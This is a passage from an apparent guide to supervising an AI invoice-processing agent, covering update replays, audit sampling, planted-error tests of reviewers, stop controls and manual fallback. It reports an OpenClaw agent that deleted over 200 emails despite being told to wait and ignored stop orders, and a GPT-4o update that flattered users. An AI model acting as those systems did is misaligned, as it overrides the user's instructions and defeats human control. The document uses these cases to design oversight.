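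Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs that might predict which cases will flip, using five updates of openly available models. The new model's confidence worked well on multiple-choice questions if the researchers already knew which ones the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, it ranked a flipped case as riskier than another case only 59% to 63% of the time on the larger of their two question sets, compared with 50% for guessing. Other signs helped on some tasks and updates but not on others. Sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model gave a clear overall gain in one of the three examples they describe.

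### Replaying 1,000 old invoices

The more dependable method is to run both versions on past work. Suppose the office runs them on 1,000 invoices with known correct results. The old version makes 20 errors and the new one makes 15.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 971 | 9 | 980 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 985 | 15 | 1,000 |

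The update fixes 14 old errors, leaves six and adds nine. Its compatibility score is 971/980, or 99.1%. A manager who sees only the totals will conclude that errors have fallen by a quarter, from 20 to 15, and will not know that nine of the 15 are new.

The new version reduces wrong payments only if the clerk catches enough of the nine new errors, which depends on whether they are in her pile. Under the old version, eight errors a day get through if she catches 80% of those in her pile of 150 flagged invoices. Suppose the six remaining errors are still in her pile, but the nine new ones are credit notes, in which a supplier gives money back. The system reads them as bills with no sign of doubt, so it doesn't flag them. She catches about five of the six and sees none of the nine, so about ten errors a day get through, two more than under the old version.

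She can see from the list what the nine have in common and where to look, which she could not have learned from the figure of 15. If the office gets 30 credit notes a day, a simple search for the words "credit note" in the scanned text can add them to her pile. Reviewing them costs 45 euros a day and, at the same catch rate, prevents about 1,440 euros of losses. Only about three errors now get through.

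The lower error total may be due to chance. The new version fixed 14 errors and introduced nine, and if the two versions were equally accurate overall, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 40% of the time. This evidence is too weak for the manager to promise anyone a quarter fewer errors. The nine new errors occurred on specific invoices, though, so the office can run those again to see whether the errors persist.

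An office without a stock of known answers can still do most of this by running both versions and having the clerk work out the correct result only where they disagree. In this example, she would check between 23 and 29 invoices, which would take under three hours at the assumed six minutes each. She would find all nine new errors but miss any error that both versions make in the same way.

A random sample of a thousand invoices may also contain no rare, expensive cases. The office should add past frauds, foreign currencies and other awkward cases, and judge each group separately. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a required result for each group before the test and stopping the update for review if any group fails. For example, the office might tolerate two more wrong expense codes but no payments to a wrong account.

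### Introducing the new version

Before the replay, the office should record what the change is, who wanted it and why, and the exact old and new versions of the model and its instructions. Where possible it should make one change at a time, or it won't know which one caused any new errors. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that a single request often passes through several separate uses of a model, each of which needs a new test. In the office these uses include reading, matching and coding.

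If the replay results are acceptable, the new version can handle 50 invoices a day while the old one processes the same 50 for comparison. At the replay's rates, the two versions would disagree on one or two invoices a day. There would be about four or five new errors in ten working days, enough to suggest whether credit notes are still the main problem. The clerk's screen should show which version handled each invoice.

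Only the people whose work or checks will change need a notice. A new expense code, for example, concerns the bookkeeper but probably not the clerk. To confirm that a person has understood the notice, the office should ask her to use the information. She could look at two misread credit notes and explain what she would do with them. Having her click "I have read this" is less reliable, because clicking easily becomes as automatic as approving a prompt.

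The old version has to remain available in case something goes wrong. Some providers let customers pin a version, which means they keep it until they choose to move. Pinning only postpones the change, because providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance*. The office should record the retirement date and start the next replay well before it. The office also needs to tell the clerk if it goes back to the old version. Otherwise she might stop checking the faded scans that the old version misreads.

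*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. When a provider releases a new model version, the organisation must suspend the affected agent until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the first two risk tiers. For an invoice system with no old version to fall back on, this would mean 100 hours of manual work a day. The office could get much of the same protection by letting the system prepare payments but holding them all until the replay is complete.

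### A sample change notice

The notice for the invented update might read:

> We start using a new version of the invoice model on Monday 12 October. On 1,000 past invoices, it made 15 errors and the old version made 20. In a new kind of error, it read nine credit notes as bills without marking any as uncertain. Every credit note therefore needs checking before five o'clock, and your queue now includes them. Faded scans still need checking too. Payment limits, permissions and approvals have not changed. The new version will handle 50 invoices a day at first, and all invoices from 26 October. If there is a problem, you can call Marta on 214. Until 31 March, she can restore the old version within ten minutes. Before Monday, please tell Marta what you would do with the two attached invoices.

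The technical details belong in the change record. The notice tells the clerk to keep checking faded scans because people who read that a system has improved may check all of its work less carefully.

### Three changes and who heard about them

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of a long-established airliner. Its software included MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

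*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how Boeing removed MCAS from the pilots' documents. In 2014 Boeing described MCAS to Southwest Airlines on two slides of a 75-page presentation. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the US aviation regulator for permission to delete MCAS from the crew manual, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The regulator agreed.

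The staff could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. Two senior managers thought someone should have told him, but neither was sure anyone had. The person who decides what users need to know should work from a record of the latest change, because a description of last month's design can lead to the wrong decision.

Boeing did not tell the vast majority of MAX pilots that MCAS existed. The company assumed that they would treat a false activation as a familiar fault and respond within four seconds. In an early simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Indonesia's investigation of the first crash, quoted by the aviation news service AIN (2019), found that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly. This was one of nine contributing factors, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air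 Flight 610* reports an investigator's view that the crash would not have happened without all nine.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second case, which did not involve a hidden function. An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and saw by Sunday the 27th that something was wrong. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

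OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Its test results were mostly positive, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A trial on a small share of cases can therefore miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. The invoice office's trial, for example, would miss overpayments if it relied on suppliers to report them.

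OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. This is the company's own account, and a record of later notices would be stronger evidence than its promise.

The third case went better, at least in how the company told people. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would start using its automatic check by default a week later, a decision it based on the safety tests described earlier. How each customer heard about the change depended on what they had already chosen:

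- Users on individual and Team plans who had never set a default received a notice in the product, and their new sessions switched automatically.
- Users who had set a different default might see a single prompt asking whether they wanted to switch.
- Nothing changed for people with a pinned default, or where a Team administrator had set one centrally.
- Enterprise customers and those using the programming interface had to opt in for the time being, and Anthropic promised to notify enterprise administrators before changing their default.

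Users could switch back with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, and administrators could set a default for everyone or disable the automatic check. Asking people who had made a choice, and telling those who hadn't, is a sensible way to limit interruptions. But the new mode also overrode standing rules broad enough to let any program run, and it left the settings files unchanged, so a user who opened her file would still see a rule that no longer applied. A change notice should therefore list the rules now in force, and the product should have a screen that shows them.

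| | 737 MAX | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Claude Code, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who heard about it | One airline, about an earlier design; not most pilots | No advance announcement; thin release notes | Public post a week ahead, plus notices in the product |
| Who could decline | Pilots could not decline what they did not know about | OpenAI mentions no choice for users | Users and administrators |
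| How to undo it | A cutout switch, if the crew recognised the fault in time | Full rollback by OpenAI, in about 24 hours | Change the mode at any time |

### Consent, notice or a log entry

A person with authority should consent beforehand to any change that lets the system do more without a person or lets people see less of what it does. In the office, this covers new permissions, tools that can send or pay, a higher review threshold, and removing an approval. It also covers a new model version, because nobody knows where it makes errors until the replay. The manager gives this consent after reading the list of new errors, and neither the vendor nor the agent can give it for her.

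Some changes stay within limits the manager has already approved but still affect somebody's work. Lowering the review threshold does not let the system do anything more on its own, but it might add 40 invoices to the clerk's queue, so she needs to be told beforehand. She also needs notice of a new order database if it will change what "no order found" means.

A log entry is enough when a change doesn't affect results, permissions or people's work. If people were notified of every such change, they would learn to ignore notices. For example, moving the program to a faster server needs only a log entry if rerunning past cases gives the same answers.

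People should be able to restrict an AI agent immediately and give notice afterwards. For example, a clerk who sees the agent sending odd emails should be able to withdraw its permission before telling the manager. Restoring that permission requires consent.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Asking the manager about every minor model update may take more of her time than the updates are worth. Medical regulators face the same problem on a larger scale, since a manufacturer may want to improve an AI device repeatedly after it goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

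The plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), explains that the guidance also covers what the labelling must include and which changes still need a new submission.

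The office could write a one-page version of the plan for minor updates to the model that reads its invoices. It would not cover new tools or permissions. The office would test each update by replaying the latest 1,000 invoices and 100 difficult ones, then running the updated model on 50 invoices a day for ten days. In the assessment, it would identify the main risk, that new errors fall outside the clerk's queue, and set limits of ten new errors in the replay, no payments to a wrong account, and 30 extra reviews a day. The example update, with nine new errors and 30 credit notes to review, would just qualify if it also passed the difficult cases. The plan would replace the manager's consent, but the clerk would still receive her notice because she needs to know about the change.

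Such a plan could let small changes to the system add up to a large one. Five updates in a row could each add nine new errors and still pass, and OpenAI's experience shows that changes that look good separately can do harm together. The office should therefore compare each new version with both the one it replaces and the one the manager last approved in person, and ask her to approve the system again when the new errors since her last approval exceed the limit.

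## Auditing finished work and adjusting autonomy

Replaying old invoices before an update tests the new version on cases whose answers the office already knows. It cannot show how well the system is handling the 850 invoices a day that nobody opens this month, or how many errors the clerk misses among the 150 flagged for her review. Her records cannot show either, because they include only the errors she notices.

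An audit sample is a random selection of finished, unreviewed invoices. A person checks it to estimate the system's error rate on all unreviewed invoices. Planting errors among the real cases provides an estimate of the clerk's catch rate. A targeted audit, in which a person checks the most suspicious-looking invoices, is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't provide an estimate of either rate.

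### A random sample of unreviewed invoices

Suppose the office draws 50 of the 850 low-risk invoices at random every day for 20 working days. An auditor processes each one again from the scan before comparing her result with the system's. At the assumed six minutes each, this takes five hours a day. Reviewing the system's result would take half as long, but she works from the scan because she is looking for plausible-looking errors, and people who see an answer first tend to accept it.

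If she finds six errors in the 1,000 invoices, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.3%. Among 850 invoices, that is two to eleven errors a day. The whole interval is below 1.5%, the rate above which a review pays for itself if the clerk catches half of the errors, so the office can go on leaving these invoices unreviewed. If she caught 80%, the threshold would be about 0.9%, which is within the interval, so the sample would not show whether a review would pay for itself. But people usually catch a smaller share of errors when errors are this rare.

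The audit is worth doing because it can detect a change in the error rate. It costs 150 euros a day in the auditor's time and, even if she finishes before the payments leave, the corrections prevent only about 60 euros of losses. But if the errors in this group rose from five a day to 17, as in the earlier example of a shift in the incoming invoices, every day of delay in noticing would cost another 2,400 euros.

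Sample size determines how long a fault can go unnoticed. If a large supplier's new layout makes the system misread all 30 of its daily invoices without flagging them as uncertain, a daily sample of 50 has an 84% chance of including at least one on the first day. A daily sample of ten takes only an hour to check, but its chance is 30% on the first day and takes five days to reach 84%. The office could start with 50 and drop to ten once the results have been steady for some time, if it can accept slower detection.

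A computer should draw the sample after the system has finished its work, so that nobody can predict which invoices the auditor will see. For invoices that the agent handles, she should audit the whole case, since steps that each look harmless can combine to produce a harmful result. She may also miss some errors herself. If she misses a fifth of them, there were probably seven or eight in the sample rather than the six she found.

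### What a clean sample shows

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen invoices are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if a manager checks 300 invoices and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A manager who checks only 30 and finds no errors can only say that the rate is probably below 10%.

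The rule is a poor test for deciding whether to leave a group of invoices unreviewed. Suppose a group passes only if all 300 sampled invoices are correct. The low-risk group, with its five errors among 850, would pass only about 17% of the time, even though leaving it unreviewed is the right decision. Allowing a few errors in a larger sample works much better. If the office checks 1,000 invoices and allows up to eight errors, the low-risk group passes about 86% of the time, and a group with an error rate of 1.5% passes only about 4% of the time.

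The manager must choose the sample size and the limit before the audit starts. If she checks the count every evening and stops on the first day it looks good, she will pass groups that would have failed the complete test. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, likewise asks organisations in its *Human review* guidance to document how they will sample an AI system's decisions, how many they will check, and what error rate they will tolerate.

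An audit of a random sample can have good results and still miss rare disasters. If one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

### Looking where the trouble is likely to be

A targeted audit is better at finding those. The auditor might check payments to accounts that changed this month, or invoices just below the 5,000-euro approval limit. She should also run a targeted audit whenever the random sample turns up an error that could have occurred elsewhere. For example, if she finds one misread total from the large supplier, she has reason to open the other 29 invoices.

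The office has to keep the results of targeted audits separate from those of the random sample. Suppose a targeted audit of 30 invoices from new suppliers finds three errors, and the same day's random sample of 50 finds none. Combining the two would give three errors in 80 invoices, or about 32 errors a day among the 850. That estimate treats the 30 invoices as typical, but the auditor chose them because she expected trouble there, and nothing suggests that the other 820 are like them.

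### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

If the clerk corrects 12 flagged invoices a day, the office can't tell how well she catches errors until it knows whether her pile contained 15 or 30. An auditor could find out by redoing invoices she has already reviewed, but if one flagged invoice in ten is wrong, the auditor would have to redo about 600 to find 60 real errors, which would take 60 hours. Testing the clerk with 60 planted errors would take three hours of her time, plus the time needed to prepare them.

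Suppose a colleague plants three errors a day among the flagged invoices for 20 days, and the clerk catches 48 of the 60. Her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 89%. If she does equally well on the 15 real errors in each day's pile, she misses between two and five of them. She has to catch two thirds for selective review to reduce errors as well as hours, and the bottom of the interval is just above that.

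A single catch rate can hide a weakness. The 48 might break down like this:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong amount | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Duplicate invoice | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Wrong bank account | 20 | 11 | 55% |

With 20 cases, the true rate for wrong accounts could be between about 32% and 77%. Even so, the rate is low enough that the office should check what her screen shows about accounts.

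The test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Redoing ten or so reviewed invoices a week gives the office some chance of finding other kinds. Someone also has to check a sample of the clerk's corrections, because a clerk who rejected every invoice would catch every planted error.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. In a later study by the same group, which used realistic X-rays of airport baggage, people missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

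Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, also found it in American security officers. The officers examined five sets of bags, and prohibited items were common in the fourth set and rare in the others, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the items were rare again.

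People miss targets partly because they stop looking sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which Cox (2026) interprets in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* as a sign that they need more evidence before reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that some misses are motor errors, which happen when people get used to answering "absent" and do so too fast. The clerk can still correct that kind of error if her screen lets her undo a click before five o'clock.

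The prevalence effect seems to apply separately to each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who finds many wrong amounts may therefore still miss a rare fraudulent account number, which is another reason to score each kind of error separately.

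None of these experiments used invoices, so the office should not rely on their numbers. But they suggest that a reviewer's catch rate can fall because the system has improved. If a better model cut the real errors in the clerk's pile from 15 a day to three, only 2% of the pile would be wrong, and she might no longer catch 80% of the errors. Three planted errors a day would measure the decline but do little to prevent it. Raising the share of wrong invoices back to 10% would take about 13 planted errors and 40 minutes of her time each day.

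Researchers have tried other remedies, mostly without success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tested seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and immediate feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In one laboratory search task, mixing known targets, with feedback, into the ordinary trials also helped, but mainly with the kinds of target people had been shown. In breast screening, inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being found than having each image read twice, so planting errors does not justify dropping the second reader.

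### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted errors for years using a system called threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was planted. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the planted image, since the bag could also contain a real threat. Likewise, after the clerk catches a planted error, she should get the original invoice back for review.

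In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, with 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable as a first indication, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for anything with consequences for an individual.

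Reliability grows with the number of planted images according to the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Raising a test's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images. In the first half-year, screeners needed 93 images to reach 0.7 and 357 to reach 0.9. Scores then rose until most screeners were close to the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart. By the last half-year, screeners needed 189 images to reach 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, and no screener had seen that many. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%. Scores may have risen because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

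At three planted errors a day, the clerk would need 34 working days to reach 100. The 60 in the example give a rough idea of how well the office's review works, but are too few to rank her against a colleague.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images (a typical gap between screeners) had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, less than their scores on planted images suggested. The scores are therefore useful for comparing people or periods, but they overestimate how many real threats get caught.

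One likely reason is that some planted images are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Most of these images showed threats projected onto loose items in a tray, where 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% for bags. Screeners may learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. The office can reduce this risk by copying real past errors and planting them in the same formats, and at the same times of day, as ordinary invoices.

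Covert tests can also check parts of the job that planted images cannot, such as searching bags by hand. An office could similarly have a colleague pose as a supplier and ask for a change of bank details, to see whether anyone makes the telephone call. Somebody then has to collect the results and act on them. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the country's airport security agency gather complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and track how it acted on the recommendations from covert tests.

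### Planting errors safely

A planted invoice must never be paid. The colleague who plants it gives its number to the payment system, which blocks payment even if the clerk approves it. Before five o'clock, a program checks that it has removed as many planted invoices as were added, and holds all the day's payments if the numbers differ. Planted invoices should enter the queue after the agent has finished, or the agent might write to a real supplier about an invoice that doesn't exist. They also have to stay out of the accounts and the error statistics.

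The office should tell its staff that it plants errors and why, but not when it does so or which errors are planted. The screeners in the airport study knew about the planted images. A clerk who discovers a secret test may reasonably conclude that her manager is trying to catch her out, and may then spend her effort spotting the tests.

The results should not lead to punishment. Sixty cases are too few to judge a person fairly, and a clerk who fears for her job can protect her score by rejecting anything slightly odd. Under European rules, many airports take low-scoring screeners off the job until they retrain and pass a test, and some also tie rewards or penalties to the scores. An office can offer training too, but it should first check whether it contributed to the errors. If the clerk misses wrong accounts, the old account number may be missing from her screen, or she may have 150 invoices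 to review and time for only 120.

The ICO suggests a related exercise called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This tests whether a reviewer sticks to a sound judgement under pressure, which planted errors do not measure.

### Why rising trust is weak evidence

People often loosen their supervision without any of these measurements, because the system seems to work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes this pattern among Claude Code users. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts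 working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as the shift from approving to monitoring described earlier, but also points out other possible causes. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. Software is unusually easy to test, so the shift may be slower in work where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. I would add that people whose agents caused trouble early on may never have reached 750 sessions.

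Users do not always interrupt an agent because they have caught an error. Claude sorted the interruptions Anthropic examined by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The steady rise also fits a simpler explanation, that people grow comfortable with a tool whether or not it has become more reliable.

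A reviewer who grows comfortable with a system can make it look better than it is. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of the 15 errors in her daily pile, and so corrects 12 invoices. If she starts to skim and catches only 40%, she corrects six. To her and her manager, the system's errors seem to have halved, which looks like a good reason to check even less. A random audit and planted errors would show that the system is making as many errors as before and that she is missing more of them.

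Anthropic's figures for its own staff are closer to what a manager needs, because they cover both results and supervision. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, so the office would want a person to check a random sample of those judgements.

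### Written conditions for changing autonomy

Before anyone sees the results, the office should write down which results would justify giving the system more freedom and which would justify taking it away. Otherwise a manager under pressure to save hours can find a reason in almost any month's figures to give the system more freedom.

Suppose an old rule sends the clerk all 50 invoices a day that carry a handwritten note, and the manager wonders whether the system could handle them alone. For 20 days, an auditor redoes all of them and compares her answers with the system's original results, before the clerk's corrections. The conditions might be:

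| Decision | Trigger | What the office does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widen | At most 8 errors in the 1,000 audited invoices, none involving a wrong account; at least 45 of the last 60 planted errors caught; no change to the model or its instructions during the audit | The manager may take this one group out of the clerk's queue, and signs the decision |
| Hold | The audit is incomplete, or any condition for widening is unmet | The clerk goes on reviewing the group |
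| Narrow, because of the system | 5 or more errors in a week's random sample of 250 low-risk invoices | The office holds low-risk payments, finds out which invoices are affected and sends those to the clerk |
| Narrow, because of the review | Fewer than 40 of the last 60 planted errors caught | A second person checks the flagged invoices until the office has fixed the cause |
| Stop a step | One payment to an unverified account, or one forbidden action by the agent | A person takes over that step at once |

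These thresholds allow for chance variation. A clerk whose true catch rate is 80% would catch at least 45 of 60 planted errors nearly nine times in ten. If the office required 48, she would fail over 40% of the time. The weekly limit of five errors would raise a false alarm about once a year if the low-risk group's error rate stayed the same. If that rate rose to 2%, the group would reach the limit in more than half of weeks. An office that has cut its sample to ten invoices a day needs five weeks to collect the same sample of 250, so it should not make that cut just after giving the system more autonomy.

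The office widens the system's autonomy only when every condition is met, but narrows it if any one trigger occurs. This is because widening late adds some hours of review, while narrowing late can lose the office money it won't get back. The office shouldn't wait for statistics before acting on the most serious errors. For example, a single payment to an unverified account shows that a safeguard has failed, even if average performance is good.

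The audit starts again when the model or its instructions change, because the earlier results came from a different system. The ICO advises organisations to have a fallback ready, such as manual review, for when results drop below the agreed tolerance, and to agree how long they will use it while developers repair the system. For the invoice office, that means knowing in advance who would do the extra checking and for how many days.

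Gathering the evidence also takes time. Auditing the handwritten notes takes 100 hours. Dropping the group from the queue saves the clerk two and a half hours a day, so the office recovers that time after 40 working days. For a group of five invoices a day, just collecting the sample would take 200 days, and the clerk may as well keep reviewing them.

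## Keeping people able to stop the process and take it over

The rule that a person immediately takes over a faulty step works only if someone can stop the step and do it herself. To stop a process, an overseer has to notice the problem while stopping still helps, and she needs the authority to act without asking first. She also needs a stop control that works regardless of how the agent interprets her instructions, and a way to leave the work in a safe state, because stopping halfway can also cause damage.

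### An agent that did not stop when told to

The safety researcher mentioned earlier, whose agent deleted her email, was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had the authority to stop the agent and noticed the problem in time, but her means of stopping it did not work. In February 2026, she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it deleted more than 200 messages.

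Yue watched the deletions and used her phone to order the agent to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake". The news reports rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. In compaction, an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more, which may have removed her instruction to wait. Whatever the cause, her orders to stop were also only text for the model to interpret.

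The agent may have had a better control. PC Gamer reproduces a reply telling Yue that sending only the word "stop" would have aborted whatever the agent was doing. Her screenshots show "do not do that" and several variations on "stop", but not the word by itself. If the reply is right, a specialist in AI safety failed to find the control under pressure. A stop control should be the first thing a worried person would try, and people should have practiced using it before they need it.

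The invented office should therefore build its stop button into the payment system, not the chat with the agent. Pressing it cancels the five o'clock payment release and revokes the agent's logins to the email and order systems. Both clerks have the button on their screens, and the manager has it on her phone. A clerk may press it without asking permission, and nobody should criticise her for a false alarm, since delaying the payments by an hour does little harm.

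Stopping the process is safe while payments are held, but not when a batch is half sent. If a clerk presses the button when the bank has accepted 400 of 915 payments, somebody has to know which 400, or the office may pay those suppliers twice when it restarts. The payment system should therefore record each payment as the bank accepts it. Isolation also limits the damage an agent can do before anyone stops it. A technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) is comfortable using such agents only inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

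### Pausing, refusing, undoing, switching off and taking over

The clerk often doesn't need to stop everything. She can intervene in several other ways, each of which leaves her with different work afterwards.

| Intervention | Example in the office | What it leaves to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Hold one supplier's payments while she telephones | Decide whether to resume |
| Refuse one action | Reject an email that quotes another supplier's prices | Make sure the agent does not try another route |
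| Undo | Restore the expense codes from before a bad change | Find later steps that used the wrong codes |
| Switch off | Cancel the five o'clock release and withdraw the agent's logins | Find the fault while invoices pile up |
| Take over | Process the invoices by hand | All the work, until somebody repairs the system |

Switching a system off does not undo what it has already done. Yue stopped the deletions by ending the program, but that did not bring her messages back. Reversing the changes is not enough either. If the clerk restores the expense codes while the faulty rule is still running, the system will change them again.

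Herrmann illustrates the smaller interventions with a car that parks itself. A driver can pause it while a group of preschoolers walks past, then let it continue. If the car is about to roll over the unprotected ground around a tree, she can briefly take the wheel or make the car change direction earlier this one time. Each intervention ends after a set time or event, so she can't forget to switch the automation back on, whereas an emergency stop ends the whole process.

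The clerk could use the same approach when a supplier changes its invoice layout. Sending all 30 of that supplier's daily invoices to her until Friday would take her an hour and a half a day, and the other 970 would continue as usual. But if she suspects fraud, the hold should last until a named person lifts it, because a hold that ends automatically could release the payment while she is still waiting for the supplier to call back.

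### Two clerks and 1,000 invoices

Taking over the process requires enough people as well as a working control. Reviewing 150 flagged invoices takes 7.5 hours a day, and auditing 50 others takes five. The office keeps two clerks for these 12.5 hours of work, and they spend much of their remaining 3.5 hours approving large payments and answering disputes.

If the system stops, there is nothing new to review or audit, so both clerks can process invoices by hand. At six minutes per invoice, they finish 160 a day, and another 840 join the backlog. After five days, 4,200 invoices are waiting. If the system flags its usual share of these when it returns, the clerks will have about 630 more invoices to review, which will take 31.5 hours.

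The figure of 160 is also optimistic. Suppliers will still call, and six minutes is the pace of clerks who did this work all day. If the clerks are now out of practice and need nine minutes, they will finish only about 107.

**Sorting by due date** helps the clerks pay the most urgent invoices first. Suppose 100 of each day's invoices are due within a week and the rest within a month. The clerks can pay those 100 every day, so a one-week outage need not make any payment late. After about a month, though, 900 older invoices will also fall due each day. The clerks also have to open the scans to find the due dates, which the system normally reads. Opening 1,000 scans for 30 seconds each would take over eight hours, leaving time to process only about 76 invoices. The office should keep a separate list of suppliers with short payment terms, so the clerks can pick out those invoices by sender.

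**Reserve staff** can add capacity during an outage. Processing the other 840 invoices each day would take 84 hours, or ten and a half more people, and keeping them permanently on the payroll would cancel out all the labour savings. The office could instead borrow four colleagues who used to process invoices. They could process another 320 a day, at a cost of 960 euros per day. They would need occasional practice, and their own departments might not be able to spare them at the end of the month.

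**A simpler backup system** can handle the easiest cases. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 invoices arrive as electronic files with labelled fields. An ordinary program without an AI model could pay an invoice if all its fields match an order and the office has paid its bank account before. If all 600 pass, the backlog grows by 240 a day instead of 840. The program won't detect anything odd about an invoice that matches, and it is no help if it fails along with the main system, for example because both need the same order database. The office should run it one day a month to check that it still works.

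| Who processes the invoices | Finished per day | Added to the backlog per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two clerks, with or without sorting | 160 | 840 |
| Two clerks and four reserves | 480 | 520 |
| Two clerks and the backup program | 760 | 240 |
| Two clerks, four reserves and the backup program | 1,080 | None |

During an outage of a few days, an office needs little more than the sorted list if most of its suppliers can wait a month for payment. If it has to pay most bills within a week, it needs the backup program and probably the reserves too.

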